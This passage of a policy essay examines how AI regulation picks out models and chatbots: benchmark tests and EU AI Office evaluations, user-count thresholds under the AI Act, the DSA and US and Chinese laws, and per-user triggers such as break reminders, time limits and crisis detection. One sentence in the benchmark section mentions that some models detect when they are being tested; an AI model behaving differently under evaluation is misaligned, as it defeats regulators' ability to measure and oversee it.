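Scores also depend on how well the tester runs the model. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It got only 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would earn about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, came fifth. A regulator that relied on this table would have exempted one of the strongest open models of early 2025. Some scores also look too high. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73% on the hardest maths problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept with many known failures, and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

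Their main remedy is a fixed procedure. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the regulator would specify the prompting method, the settings and the number of runs. If it got a substantially better result than the provider with the same method, its result would count. Agent tests are harder to standardise, because results depend on the tools the tester gives the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues think basic tools are enough, since the aim is to compare models and not to find the limits of what each can do. That works for ranking models but not for testing whether one can help build a weapon, because a determined criminal may try much harder than the tester did. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

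Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might no longer separate the best models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro would not last much longer. Their example of a reference model for February 2025 was GPT-4o, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold and instructions every six months. That would keep the test useful, but a provider starting a long training run would not know which test would apply when the run ended.

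Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, which lets a model score well by remembering the answers. For a legal threshold, accidental leakage mostly creates false positives, because it makes models look more capable than they are. Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem, but then providers can't use them to test their own models. A sensible compromise is for providers to use public benchmarks and for the regulator to check doubtful cases with hidden ones, which Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for.

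### Who can run the tests

The AI Office has a new power to test models itself, but it normally requests information under Article 91 first. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

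The European Commission set detailed rules for these evaluations in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the procedural rules also covered access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access matters because a tester who can only send questions to a finished product may be unable to distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards block.

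The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official's July 2026 figures of 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, not all of whom necessarily test models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reported that the posts still depended on the 2027 EU budget.

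If tens of models cross the compute threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, the safety team would have perhaps one or two people for each. The team could run the less demanding benchmarks on all of them, but not thorough tests for dangerous abilities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is probably the only realistic option for now, though it leaves less attention for the weaker but dangerous models that worry Vanschoren.

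Outside experts can do some of the testing. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office is also developing a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it at a workshop in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

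The Office plans another workshop for January 2027 on giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's for an extended period. Evaluators could then examine models that a company uses only internally, along with its staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open how much access they should get, how long they should stay, and when a provider may delay or censor their findings.

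## The case for counting users

Compute thresholds and capability tests pick out the strongest models. A weaker model can still do harm if a hundred million people rely on it, and a threshold based on user numbers would cover that model. Röttger and colleagues make the fullest case for such a threshold. Legislators have set user thresholds ranging from 100,000 monthly users in China to 45 million in the EU.

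### How small biases add up

A chatbot influences what its users know through the facts it mentions and the way it frames disputes. Each answer may change one person's beliefs only slightly, but Röttger and colleagues argue that these changes add up to an effect on society when one model has millions of users. They trace the risk to bias, in the broad sense of a tendency to present information selectively.

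Most of their examples are undramatic. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it might sway voters. A model that uses gender stereotypes in stories could reinforce them in areas that the AI Act's rules on hiring and lending don't cover. A model that favours American customs may slowly make other cultures more American. A model that gets climate science wrong may give many people the same misconception.

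Any reasonably capable language model can have biases, such as a political slant, so the risk does not depend on frontier capability. Nor does it depend on malicious users, because the harm arises when people ask ordinary questions. Developers need different methods to find these biases than to detect misuse. A request for help with a toxin looks suspicious by itself, but a political slant may only become visible when someone compares thousands of answers that each look harmless.

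Röttger and colleagues accept that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They base their claim that milder harms are already occurring on how widely people use these models, and they support it with examples rather than measurements. Some effect is plausible, but its size is much harder to determine.

The argument also has a gap, since many smaller models with the same bias could do as much harm as one popular model. Suppose a biased model changes the vote of one user in 2,000. With 10,000 users it would change five votes, and with 40 million it would change 20,000, enough to decide a close election. But forty models with a million users each would also change 20,000 votes if they all had the same bias. A single popular model is worse only if the smaller models' biases would have differed and partly cancelled out. That seems likely for contested political questions but less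 likely for stereotypes that most models learn from similar text. For those stereotypes, a threshold on each model's users would miss much of the problem.

### Whether the duties would fit the risk

A model that the EU classified as posing systemic risk because of its reach would have the same duties as a frontier model. Röttger and colleagues asked whether those duties would address bias, and compared them with the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The draft singled out four systemic risks, all tied to frontier capabilities, and listed risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only as further risks that providers might consider.

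Some of the duties, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, have little to do with bias. Others are general enough to help. For example, the risk reports that providers have to write could include tests for bias. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the duties "seem compatible" with risks from reach. That is a weak test, because a provider could meet most of the duties by addressing the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, which a weaker model may be unable to help with anyway.

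Röttger and colleagues also warn that a threshold based only on reach would burden more providers and could distract from what some people consider the most critical risks. Rules about bias are politically contentious, and some governments see bias as a social question rather than a matter of technical safety. Regulators would need experts on social effects as well as security, which would be difficult for an AI Office that already has few people to test models. Röttger and colleagues do not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. They claim that the EU could use reach as one criterion among several, but leave open whether it should.

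User counts also don't show where people use a model. A model that helps forty engineers run a power grid has very few users but could do great damage. Röttger and colleagues exclude such cases, along with AI's overall effects on jobs, because counting one model's users would not capture them.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The AI Act already mentions reach. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account when it uses its power to designate models under Article 51(1)(b), and two of them concern users:

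- Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes this once at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have access to the model.
- Point (g) is the number of registered end-users. The Act gives no figure for it.

The presumption in point (f) is much weaker than the one for compute, which by itself puts a model in the systemic-risk class unless the provider successfully contests it. If a model has 10,000 business users, the Act presumes only that it meets one criterion on the list. The Commission must still consider the others, including the model's size, training data and benchmark results, before it decides whether to put the model in that class. The provider has no extra duties until the Commission makes that decision.

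The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is also an odd measure of reach. A freelance translator and a bank with 50,000 employees each count as one business user. The wording covers businesses that have access to the model, even if they rarely use it. A company that downloads an open model from a public website may never register with anyone, so a very popular open model could have few or no registered business users.

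It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Recital 111 supports this, since it says a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a recital cannot override an article, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model would have a good argument against designation. Röttger and colleagues consider using reach legally feasible, though the legal case looks stronger if the Commission uses it to decide about models already close to the frontier.

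### How to count a model's users

The AI Act does not explain how to count end-users. Röttger and colleagues would count the people who send a model more than N requests within a period T, such as a month. N should be higher than one, so that someone who tries a model once does not count, but low enough to include casual users.

The company that hosts a chatbot can count users with accounts from its own records, and it probably tracks a similar number already. It would count users without accounts by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This is less accurate because someone who uses both a phone and an office computer, or a VPN, which hides the user's real address, may be counted more than once, while a household that shares a connection may be counted as one user.

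The main difficulty in counting users arises with API access, where the developer sees one customer who may have millions of users. Röttger and colleagues therefore want every company that makes a model available to users, not only its developer, to report its user numbers to the regulator, which would add them together.

Here is an invented example for one model in one month:

| Where people use the model | Who reports | Users above N requests |
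|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot, with an account | Developer | 3,000,000 |
| Developer's chatbot, without an account | Developer | 400,000 |
| Developer's API | Developer | 20,000 |
| A homework app built on the API | The app's owner | 2,000,000 |
| Total | | 5,420,000 |

If the regulator relied on the API figure for outside products, it would miss nearly all of the homework app's users. If it used the combined total, it would count some people more than once. For example, if 500,000 people use both the chatbot and the homework app, the total is about 10% too high. The regulator would also count the app's owner once as an API customer. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. The effect might not be negligible for a model built into dozens of popular products, but a 10% error would matter only if the total were near the threshold.

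Some regular chatbot users would not count as users of any model. Suppose N is 10 and a chatbot automatically divides each person's requests among three models. If someone sends 24 requests in a month, each model might receive only eight. This happens because the AI Act focuses on models. A law about chatbots could avoid the problem by counting requests to the whole service.

Companies would send the regulator a simple spreadsheet each month with one row per model. Röttger and colleagues leave two thresholds to be calibrated.

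The first is a reporting threshold, based on how many people use any of a company's general-purpose models. They expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The regulator could adjust it to cover, say, 90% of all users or the 100 largest companies. They prefer this to a threshold based on revenue or staff because a small company can have many users.

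The second threshold is the trigger itself, the total number of users at which reach starts to count toward systemic risk. They suggest setting it in the millions. Nobody outside the companies knows current user numbers, so they recommend that reporting start several months before the regulator fixes either threshold.

The reporting threshold leaves out people who use small apps. If it were 5,000 users, 300 apps with 4,000 users each would have 1.2 million users between them, and none would report. This gap is small if, as Röttger and colleagues expect, a few large companies serve most people, but it could be large if many small products share one model.

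There are two ways to estimate a model's use without relying on company figures. One is to survey the public, but people often don't know which model they are using, let alone which version. A survey would also need a large sample in every member state, probably every month. The other is to use public signs of popularity, such as downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, search traffic or mentions on social media. Closed models have no downloads, and a download doesn't show how many people use the copy, whether they live in the EU, or when they stop. Some of these signs are also easy to inflate. Neither method is a sound basis for legal duties, although a survey could still reveal that a company's own figure was far too low.

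The count would miss people who run a model on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues doubt that there are enough such users to affect a threshold in the millions. They also do not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand any of these reports, so the scheme might need new legislation.

### The EU's threshold of 45 million

The EU has counted online services' users since 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The strictest duties are for services with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission can adjust this number if the population changes substantially. These duties apply only once the Commission designates a service. It had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

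Services must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Recital 77 and the Commission's 2023 guidance help them decide who counts as an active user. For a search engine, one query in a month is enough. This test is much broader than the method Röttger and colleagues propose, and it gives someone who searches all day no more weight than someone who searches once.

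Companies have gone to court over how their users are counted. Zalando is an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part counts as a platform under the DSA. In *Zalando v Commission*, the company argued that only about 30 million of its more than 83 million monthly users should count. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen outside sellers' products. A company that wants to count only some of its users therefore needs records that separate them from the rest.

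A week later the court ruled for Meta and TikTok in a dispute about fees. Designated services pay for their own supervision, and the fee depends partly on user numbers. The court found that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. It annulled the fee decisions but left their effects in place for up to a year to give the Commission time to correct the mistake. The court did not reject the method, but the ruling shows that a counting method needs a proper legal basis before any money depends on it. The unfilled values N and T could need one too.

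In November 2025 Amazon lost a challenge to the threshold. It argued that large online marketplaces do not pose systemic risks and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court held that legislators have wide discretion in such matters and could reasonably conclude that marketplaces with more than 45 million users may pose such risks, for example by exposing many consumers to illegal products. EU legislators can therefore base duties on size without first proving that each large service is dangerous, though the ruling doesn't establish that size is a good proxy for risk.

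### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT shows how a user threshold works for an AI product. OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's web search feature, ChatGPT search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports that the feature grew from 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. Average monthly users reached 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold.

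The Commission took nearly another year to act. In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 159 million users, and the Commission was still assessing the service (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to September 2026.

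The extra duties will therefore begin more than two years after OpenAI launched the search feature. A user threshold makes some of this delay unavoidable, because a service has to become popular first. But much of the delay came after the user count was clear, while the Commission worked out what kind of service ChatGPT was.

The classification matters because the DSA applies to search engines and to platforms that distribute other people's content, and a chatbot is not quite either. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that if the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, it might have implied that the model's answers were someone else's content. OpenAI might then have had a claim to the protection that platform law generally gives companies from liability for what their users upload.

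As a result, the designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. In Stan's example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Such a conversation is closer to the kind of influence that worries Röttger and colleagues.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are more hopeful in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They point out that although the search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which they think may include the chat function. It is unclear whether the Commission will read the law this way. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the designation to help outside researchers, who can request data from designated services to study systemic risks. Researchers could use that data to start measuring the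 effects that supporters of counting users have so far mostly assumed.

OpenAI differs from Zalando in that it can apparently tell which of its users searched the web, so it can publish a separate figure for them. That figure was still above the threshold, but a smaller chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 20 million use its search feature, could stay below it if only those 20 million counted.

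### One million users in US state bills

Legislators in California, Utah and Nebraska all chose one million monthly users, but they combined the number with different conditions.

| Measure | Other conditions | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 942 | Generates images, video or audio; open to the public in California | Label AI-generated content and offer a free tool to detect it | Signed in 2024 |
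| Utah HB 286 | Minors likely to use the chatbot; developer above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a child protection plan and report incidents | Failed in March 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Minors likely to use the chatbot; provider with at least $25 million in revenue | Publish a child protection plan and report incidents | Failed in April 2026 |

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. A user threshold makes sense here because compute is a poor guide to the harm these systems can do. The image model in the Commission's guidelines needed only about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold for systemic risk, yet a popular image generator can spread convincing fakes widely. However, a user count misses people who download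 an open model and run it at home. AB 853 partly addresses this by placing duties on sites that host such models for download, starting in 2027.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used a user count only as the last of several tests. The bill required child protection plans from "large frontier developers", defined by compute and revenue, if they operated a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least one million monthly active users. The chatbot did not have to run on a frontier model. But a company whose companion app had 20 million teenage users would have had no duties under the bill if it had built the app on another company's model. The bill used compute to decide who had to protect children, although compute is a proxy for catastrophic risk, which has little to do with child protection.

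The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) separated the two risks. Frontier developers would have had to plan for catastrophes, and "large chatbot providers" for harm to children, with no compute test for the second group. This is the better design, since it would have covered the companion app if its owner and affiliates earned $25 million a year. The state's attorney general could have updated several definitions each year, but would have had to prefer ones that companies could apply in advance and outsiders could verify. None of the definitions open to update contained the million-user figure.

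Neither bill defined an active user or required the million users to live in the state. Nebraska has only about two million people, so a local count would have exempted almost everyone. The drafters presumably meant users anywhere, but the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) described the threshold as 10 million users in the United States, ten times the number in the bill.

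Both bills failed for reasons that had little to do with user counts. Utah's won unanimous support in a House committee but stalled after the White House called it "unfixable" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The House Speaker said he understood the administration's concern about states making rules on national security. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and ended in the file of bills not passed, according to the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group.

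In Nebraska, the committee voted to replace the bill's entire text with LB 939, which would have required chatbot platforms with human-like features to put their users' well-being ahead of profit. The legislature indefinitely postponed the bill on 17 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083*. State laws on companion chatbots have generally taken the same approach as LB 939, and apply regardless of how many users a chatbot has.

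### China's use of a lower threshold

China has a far lower threshold for a narrower group of products. Five government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April, and these took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in a continuing emotional interaction with the public, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*). The law firm Han Kun (2026) gives virtual partners and AI counselling as typical examples. Ordinary customer service bots and work assistants fall outside the rules.

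In China, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial cyberspace authority when its service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Either number is enough, so a service with a million accounts and only 20,000 active users still has to report. As a share of the population, the 100,000-user threshold is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 45 million.

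But the user count does not determine whether the measures cover a service. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that every provider must also complete an assessment before launch. Han Kun lists further triggers, including major changes to the service caused by new technology and possible risks to national security or the public interest. Reaching the threshold therefore triggers another assessment of a service that the authorities already know about. This avoids the main weakness of user thresholds, that they apply only after many people have been exposed. But it costs more, because even a tiny start-up must complete the first assessment.

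A second assessment can also use evidence that did not exist at launch. The draft of the measures, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarised, required assessments to cover the number of users, how long they used the service, their ages and their complaints. A provider with 100,000 active users has data on all of these.

The draft combined this service-wide trigger with a per-user one. Its text, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu published in December 2025, required providers to remind users to take a break, through a pop-up or similar means, once they had used a service continuously for more than two hours. This requirement would have applied even to a service with only a few hundred users.

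## The case for looking at how one person uses a chatbot

Counting users makes sense when a harm consists of small effects on very many people, but emotional harm from a chatbot happens to one person at a time. If a teenager comes to depend on a chatbot, sees less of her friends and types that she wants to die, the danger to her depends on what the chatbot replies, how many hours she spends with it and how the company responds, not on how many other people use it.

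Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave a similar reason for his state's law on AI companions in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He said that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a regular reminder interrupts the growing attachment. If attachment grows through long conversations, a rule to address it has to depend on how each person uses the chatbot.

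Total harm still depends on how many people use a service, which is a good reason for a regulator with few staff to investigate the biggest services first. It is a weaker reason to exempt small services, especially from duties as easy as sending a reminder.

### Coverage without a minimum size

Most state laws on companion chatbots set no minimum number of users, and bills that do are rare.

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorts state and federal bills by how they define the products they regulate. It lists eleven approaches: five for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental health chatbots. Only one uses the number of users, and the two bills listed under it are the one-million-user bills that failed in Utah and Nebraska.

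The state laws place their duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. It doesn't matter which company made the underlying language model (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). A start-up that builds a virtual boyfriend on another company's model is therefore responsible for the chatbot under these laws, but would not have been under Utah's bill.

Size does affect one duty in SB 1119, which California enacted in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that let children use their companion chatbots to pay for independent child safety audits, but exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption is sensible because an audit is a large fixed cost, while the number of reminders a company sends depends on use. The penalties have no size threshold, but a popular service still risks far more than a small one because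 a company can owe up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

### Capability, behaviour or intent

Gluck and Fryc divide definitions of companion chatbots into three groups, which look at the chatbot's capability, its behaviour or the developer's intent.

In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) use California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, as their model for capability. The bill defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The definition, which SB 1119 keeps, does not depend on the company's purpose, and Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

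New York's law is the model for behaviour. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion does all of the following:

- remembers earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions"
- keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The system must also be "designed to simulate" a lasting human-like relationship, so New York's definition depends partly on intent as well.

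The GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, is the model for definitions based on the developer's intent. Gluck and Fryc say these cover chatbots that a developer designs or markets to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship.

Here is how the definitions would probably apply to four invented products:

| Product | Capability (SB 243) | Behaviour (New York) | Intent (GUARD Act) |
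|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual girlfriend that remembers the user and asks how he feels | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A virtual girlfriend that never asks an unprompted question | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A general-purpose assistant with a memory, in which some users confide | Probably covered | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
| An airline's customer service bot | Not covered if the airline uses it only for that | Not covered if the airline uses it only for that | Not covered |

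The treatment of general-purpose assistants is the most important difference. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who, as Lecher reports, died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a definition based on intent could miss the product that prompted the law.

Capability therefore seems the best basis for the definition if the aim is to prevent emotional harm, because people become attached to products that nobody designed for that purpose. But the definition then also covers many chatbots that people rarely use for company. Per-user triggers make this less of a problem, because the owner of a homework assistant never has to send the three-hour reminder if nobody talks to it for three hours at a stretch.

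Other states' laws don't depend on relationships. Eichen and Leong found that the broadest laws, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation.

### Reminders and time limits

New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it need not suggest a break. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the rule protects users of all ages, and violations can cost a company up to $15,000 a day.

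SB 243 sets the same interval, but only for users the company knows are minors, and the notification must also remind them to take a break. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the intervals in eleven states as of June. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

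Federal bills vary more. In September 2025, Senator Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act, which would cover chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate a relationship or therapeutic communication. It would require a pop-up telling users of any age that they are not talking to a human, shown at the start of each interaction and "not less frequently than every 60 minutes" after that.

The *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), which Husted and Senator Andy Kim introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would require the notices only for minors and vary them by the chatbot's purpose. Educational chatbots would have to remind minors every three hours that they are not human. Companion chatbots would have to do so every hour and also prompt a break every 90 minutes. Chatbots for mental health support would have to give the reminder and prompt a break every hour, and minors could use them only under the supervision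 of a licensed professional.

The educational tier includes only chatbots that cannot offer companionship, and the companion tier includes only those that companies market, or people reasonably use, mainly for companionship. A tutoring chatbot that a lonely pupil could befriend may belong to neither, in which case none of the timed notices would apply to it.

Another federal bill, the SAFE Bots Act, would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a House committee has passed a package that includes it.

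By default, SB 1119 will limit a child to one hour in a continuous session with a companion chatbot and two hours a day across all of one company's companion chatbots. A parent needs a linked account to change either limit. The law also requires "usage reminders" and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, but sets no interval for either.

| Measure | Trigger | Users | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
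| New York's AI companion law | Every three hours | All | Notice that the companion is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Every three hours | Known minors | The same notice, plus a reminder to take a break | In force since January 2026; reminder ends in January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | One hour per session, two hours per day | Minors | Time limit | Signed in September 2026; limits start in July 2027 |
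| California AB 1988 | Two crisis expressions in 72 hours | All | Pause until a person reviews the chat | Stalled in the Senate in June 2026 |
| CHAT Act | Every 60 minutes | All | Pop-up that the chatbot is not human | Federal bill |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Every 60 minutes to three hours, depending on purpose | Minors | Notice; break prompts for companion and mental health chatbots | Federal bill |

California's SB 1119 repeals the three-hour reminder when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own time limits and reminders don't start until 1 July. For the six months in between, the state will apparently require neither the old reminder nor the new measures.

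### A trigger based on what the user writes

Hours of use are only a rough guide to whether someone is in danger. AB 1988, a California bill by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, would have used a more direct sign, "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or others. The company would have had to identify these from context, not only from keywords.

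Under the April 2026 version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the first such statement leads to a warning. The chatbot must acknowledge the user's distress, encourage the user to seek human support and display the contact details of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. If the system detects another such statement within 72 hours, the conversation stops until a human moderator reads the statements in context and decides what to do.

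An earlier version of the bill would have required a 20-minute pause in the conversation. Human review allows for more judgement, but the bill sets no deadline for it. At a small company with nobody on duty at night, a distressed user could lose access until morning. The chatbot would still display the crisis line, and the pause is probably safer than letting a bad conversation continue, though some users may feel abandoned.

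Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill, and the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting it. It passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate committee, which cancelled three hearings in June 2026 at Pellerin's request. SB 243 still requires California companies to have a protocol for when a user mentions suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, SB 1119 will add duties toward children. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm will have to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

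### How the UK checks on gamblers

The UK already uses a per-user trigger for online gambling. Since February 2025, the Gambling Commission has required companies to search public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court debts, when a customer's deposits exceed their withdrawals by more than £150 in any 30-day period. The threshold was £500 when the checks began in August 2024.

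For example, a customer who deposits £400 and withdraws £300 within 30 days has net deposits of £100 and needs no check, but one who deposits £200 and withdraws nothing does need a check. The deposits are only a reason to look more closely at the second customer, much as training compute can be a reason to test a model. They don't show that the customer has a problem, since many people can afford to lose £200.

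Unlike the gambling checks, the time-based chatbot rules have no second step. A contented adult and a desperate one get the same notice after three hours. AB 1988 came closer to the gambling checks because crossing its threshold would have led a person to look at the case.

Gambling companies have exact records of every payment, which makes their threshold easier to apply than a limit on hours of conversation. But each company counts only the deposits made with it, so someone who deposits £100 with each of three companies may never trigger a check.

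### When a session starts and ends

A three-hour rule depends on what counts as continuous use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* criticises SB 243 for leaving this open. If a user goes to the bathroom for a few minutes and comes back, it is unclear whether the same interaction continues or the three hours start again.

A text chatbot's records show when a user sent each message, but not how long the user was paying attention. One solution is to set a maximum gap. Messages closer together than the gap belong to the same session, and the session lasts from its first message to its last. Suppose a teenager chats from 5:00 to 7:50, eats dinner, and chats again from 8:10 to 10:30. With a maximum gap of 15 minutes, she has two sessions, both under three hours, and gets no reminder. With a gap of 30 minutes, she has one session of five and a half hours and should get a reminder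 when she returns from dinner.

A daily limit avoids much of this problem. Under SB 1119's default settings, the same teenager would reach her two-hour limit at around 7:00 or a little later, depending on how long she paused after the first hour. The law does not say how long that pause must be, so she might be able to start a new session immediately. The company still has to decide how much time to count if she sends one message every ten minutes while watching a film.

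An account does not always correspond to one person. Two sisters who share an account and each use it for two hours look like one person who used it for four. One girl with two accounts looks like two moderate users. A company could try to tell people apart by their writing or their devices, but it would have to analyse its users more closely.

Nobody adds up a child's use across companies. SB 1119 counts time on all of a company's companion chatbots together, so the company can't restart the count each time a child switches character. But a child with apps from three companies could still spend six hours a day on them without exceeding any default limit. To prevent this, companies would have to share user records, or the phone's operating system would have to keep a total.

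### Age checks and privacy

A reminder for all users, like New York's, requires very little personal data. The service has to time the current session and can delete the timing data afterwards. A rule for minors also requires the company to know which users are minors.

SB 243 requires its reminder only if the company actually knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks may never have to send one. Oregon's law also covers users the company has reason to believe are minors. SB 1119 requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children. Those protections include the time limits, so a company that did not check ages would have to limit adults to two hours a day too, which few popular services are likely to choose.

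For apps, much of the age checking will happen on the phone. Eichen and Leong explain that another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass on one of four age brackets to app developers. The chatbot company learns less from a bracket than it would from a date of birth. Someone who uses a web browser may have to submit to facial analysis, government identification or a cryptographic method that confirms only whether the person is a minor. California's proposed regulations do not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient.

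Age checks create new risks. Sparzynski and Frei (2025), in *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, report that free-market and digital rights groups opposed the original bill partly because children would have had to give companies government IDs or biometric data. They mention a breach of ID photos that the messaging service Discord used for age checks. In another case, an unprotected system exposed intimate content from about 400,000 users of two companion apps. A similar leak would be worse if it also revealed users' identities.

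CHAT Act 2.0 only requires users to provide their age and date of birth, which is less intrusive but easier to falsify. A second New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, also tries to limit the intrusion. It requires companies to offer a way to verify age without government identification and to delete age data after the check, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

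AB 1988 would have required the closest monitoring, because software would have analysed conversations for signs of crisis and a stranger would sometimes have read them. That may be justified to prevent a suicide, but it could also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot. Measures that track danger most closely tend to need the most private information, so it is hard to protect privacy just by choosing a better trigger.

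### Objections to the laws

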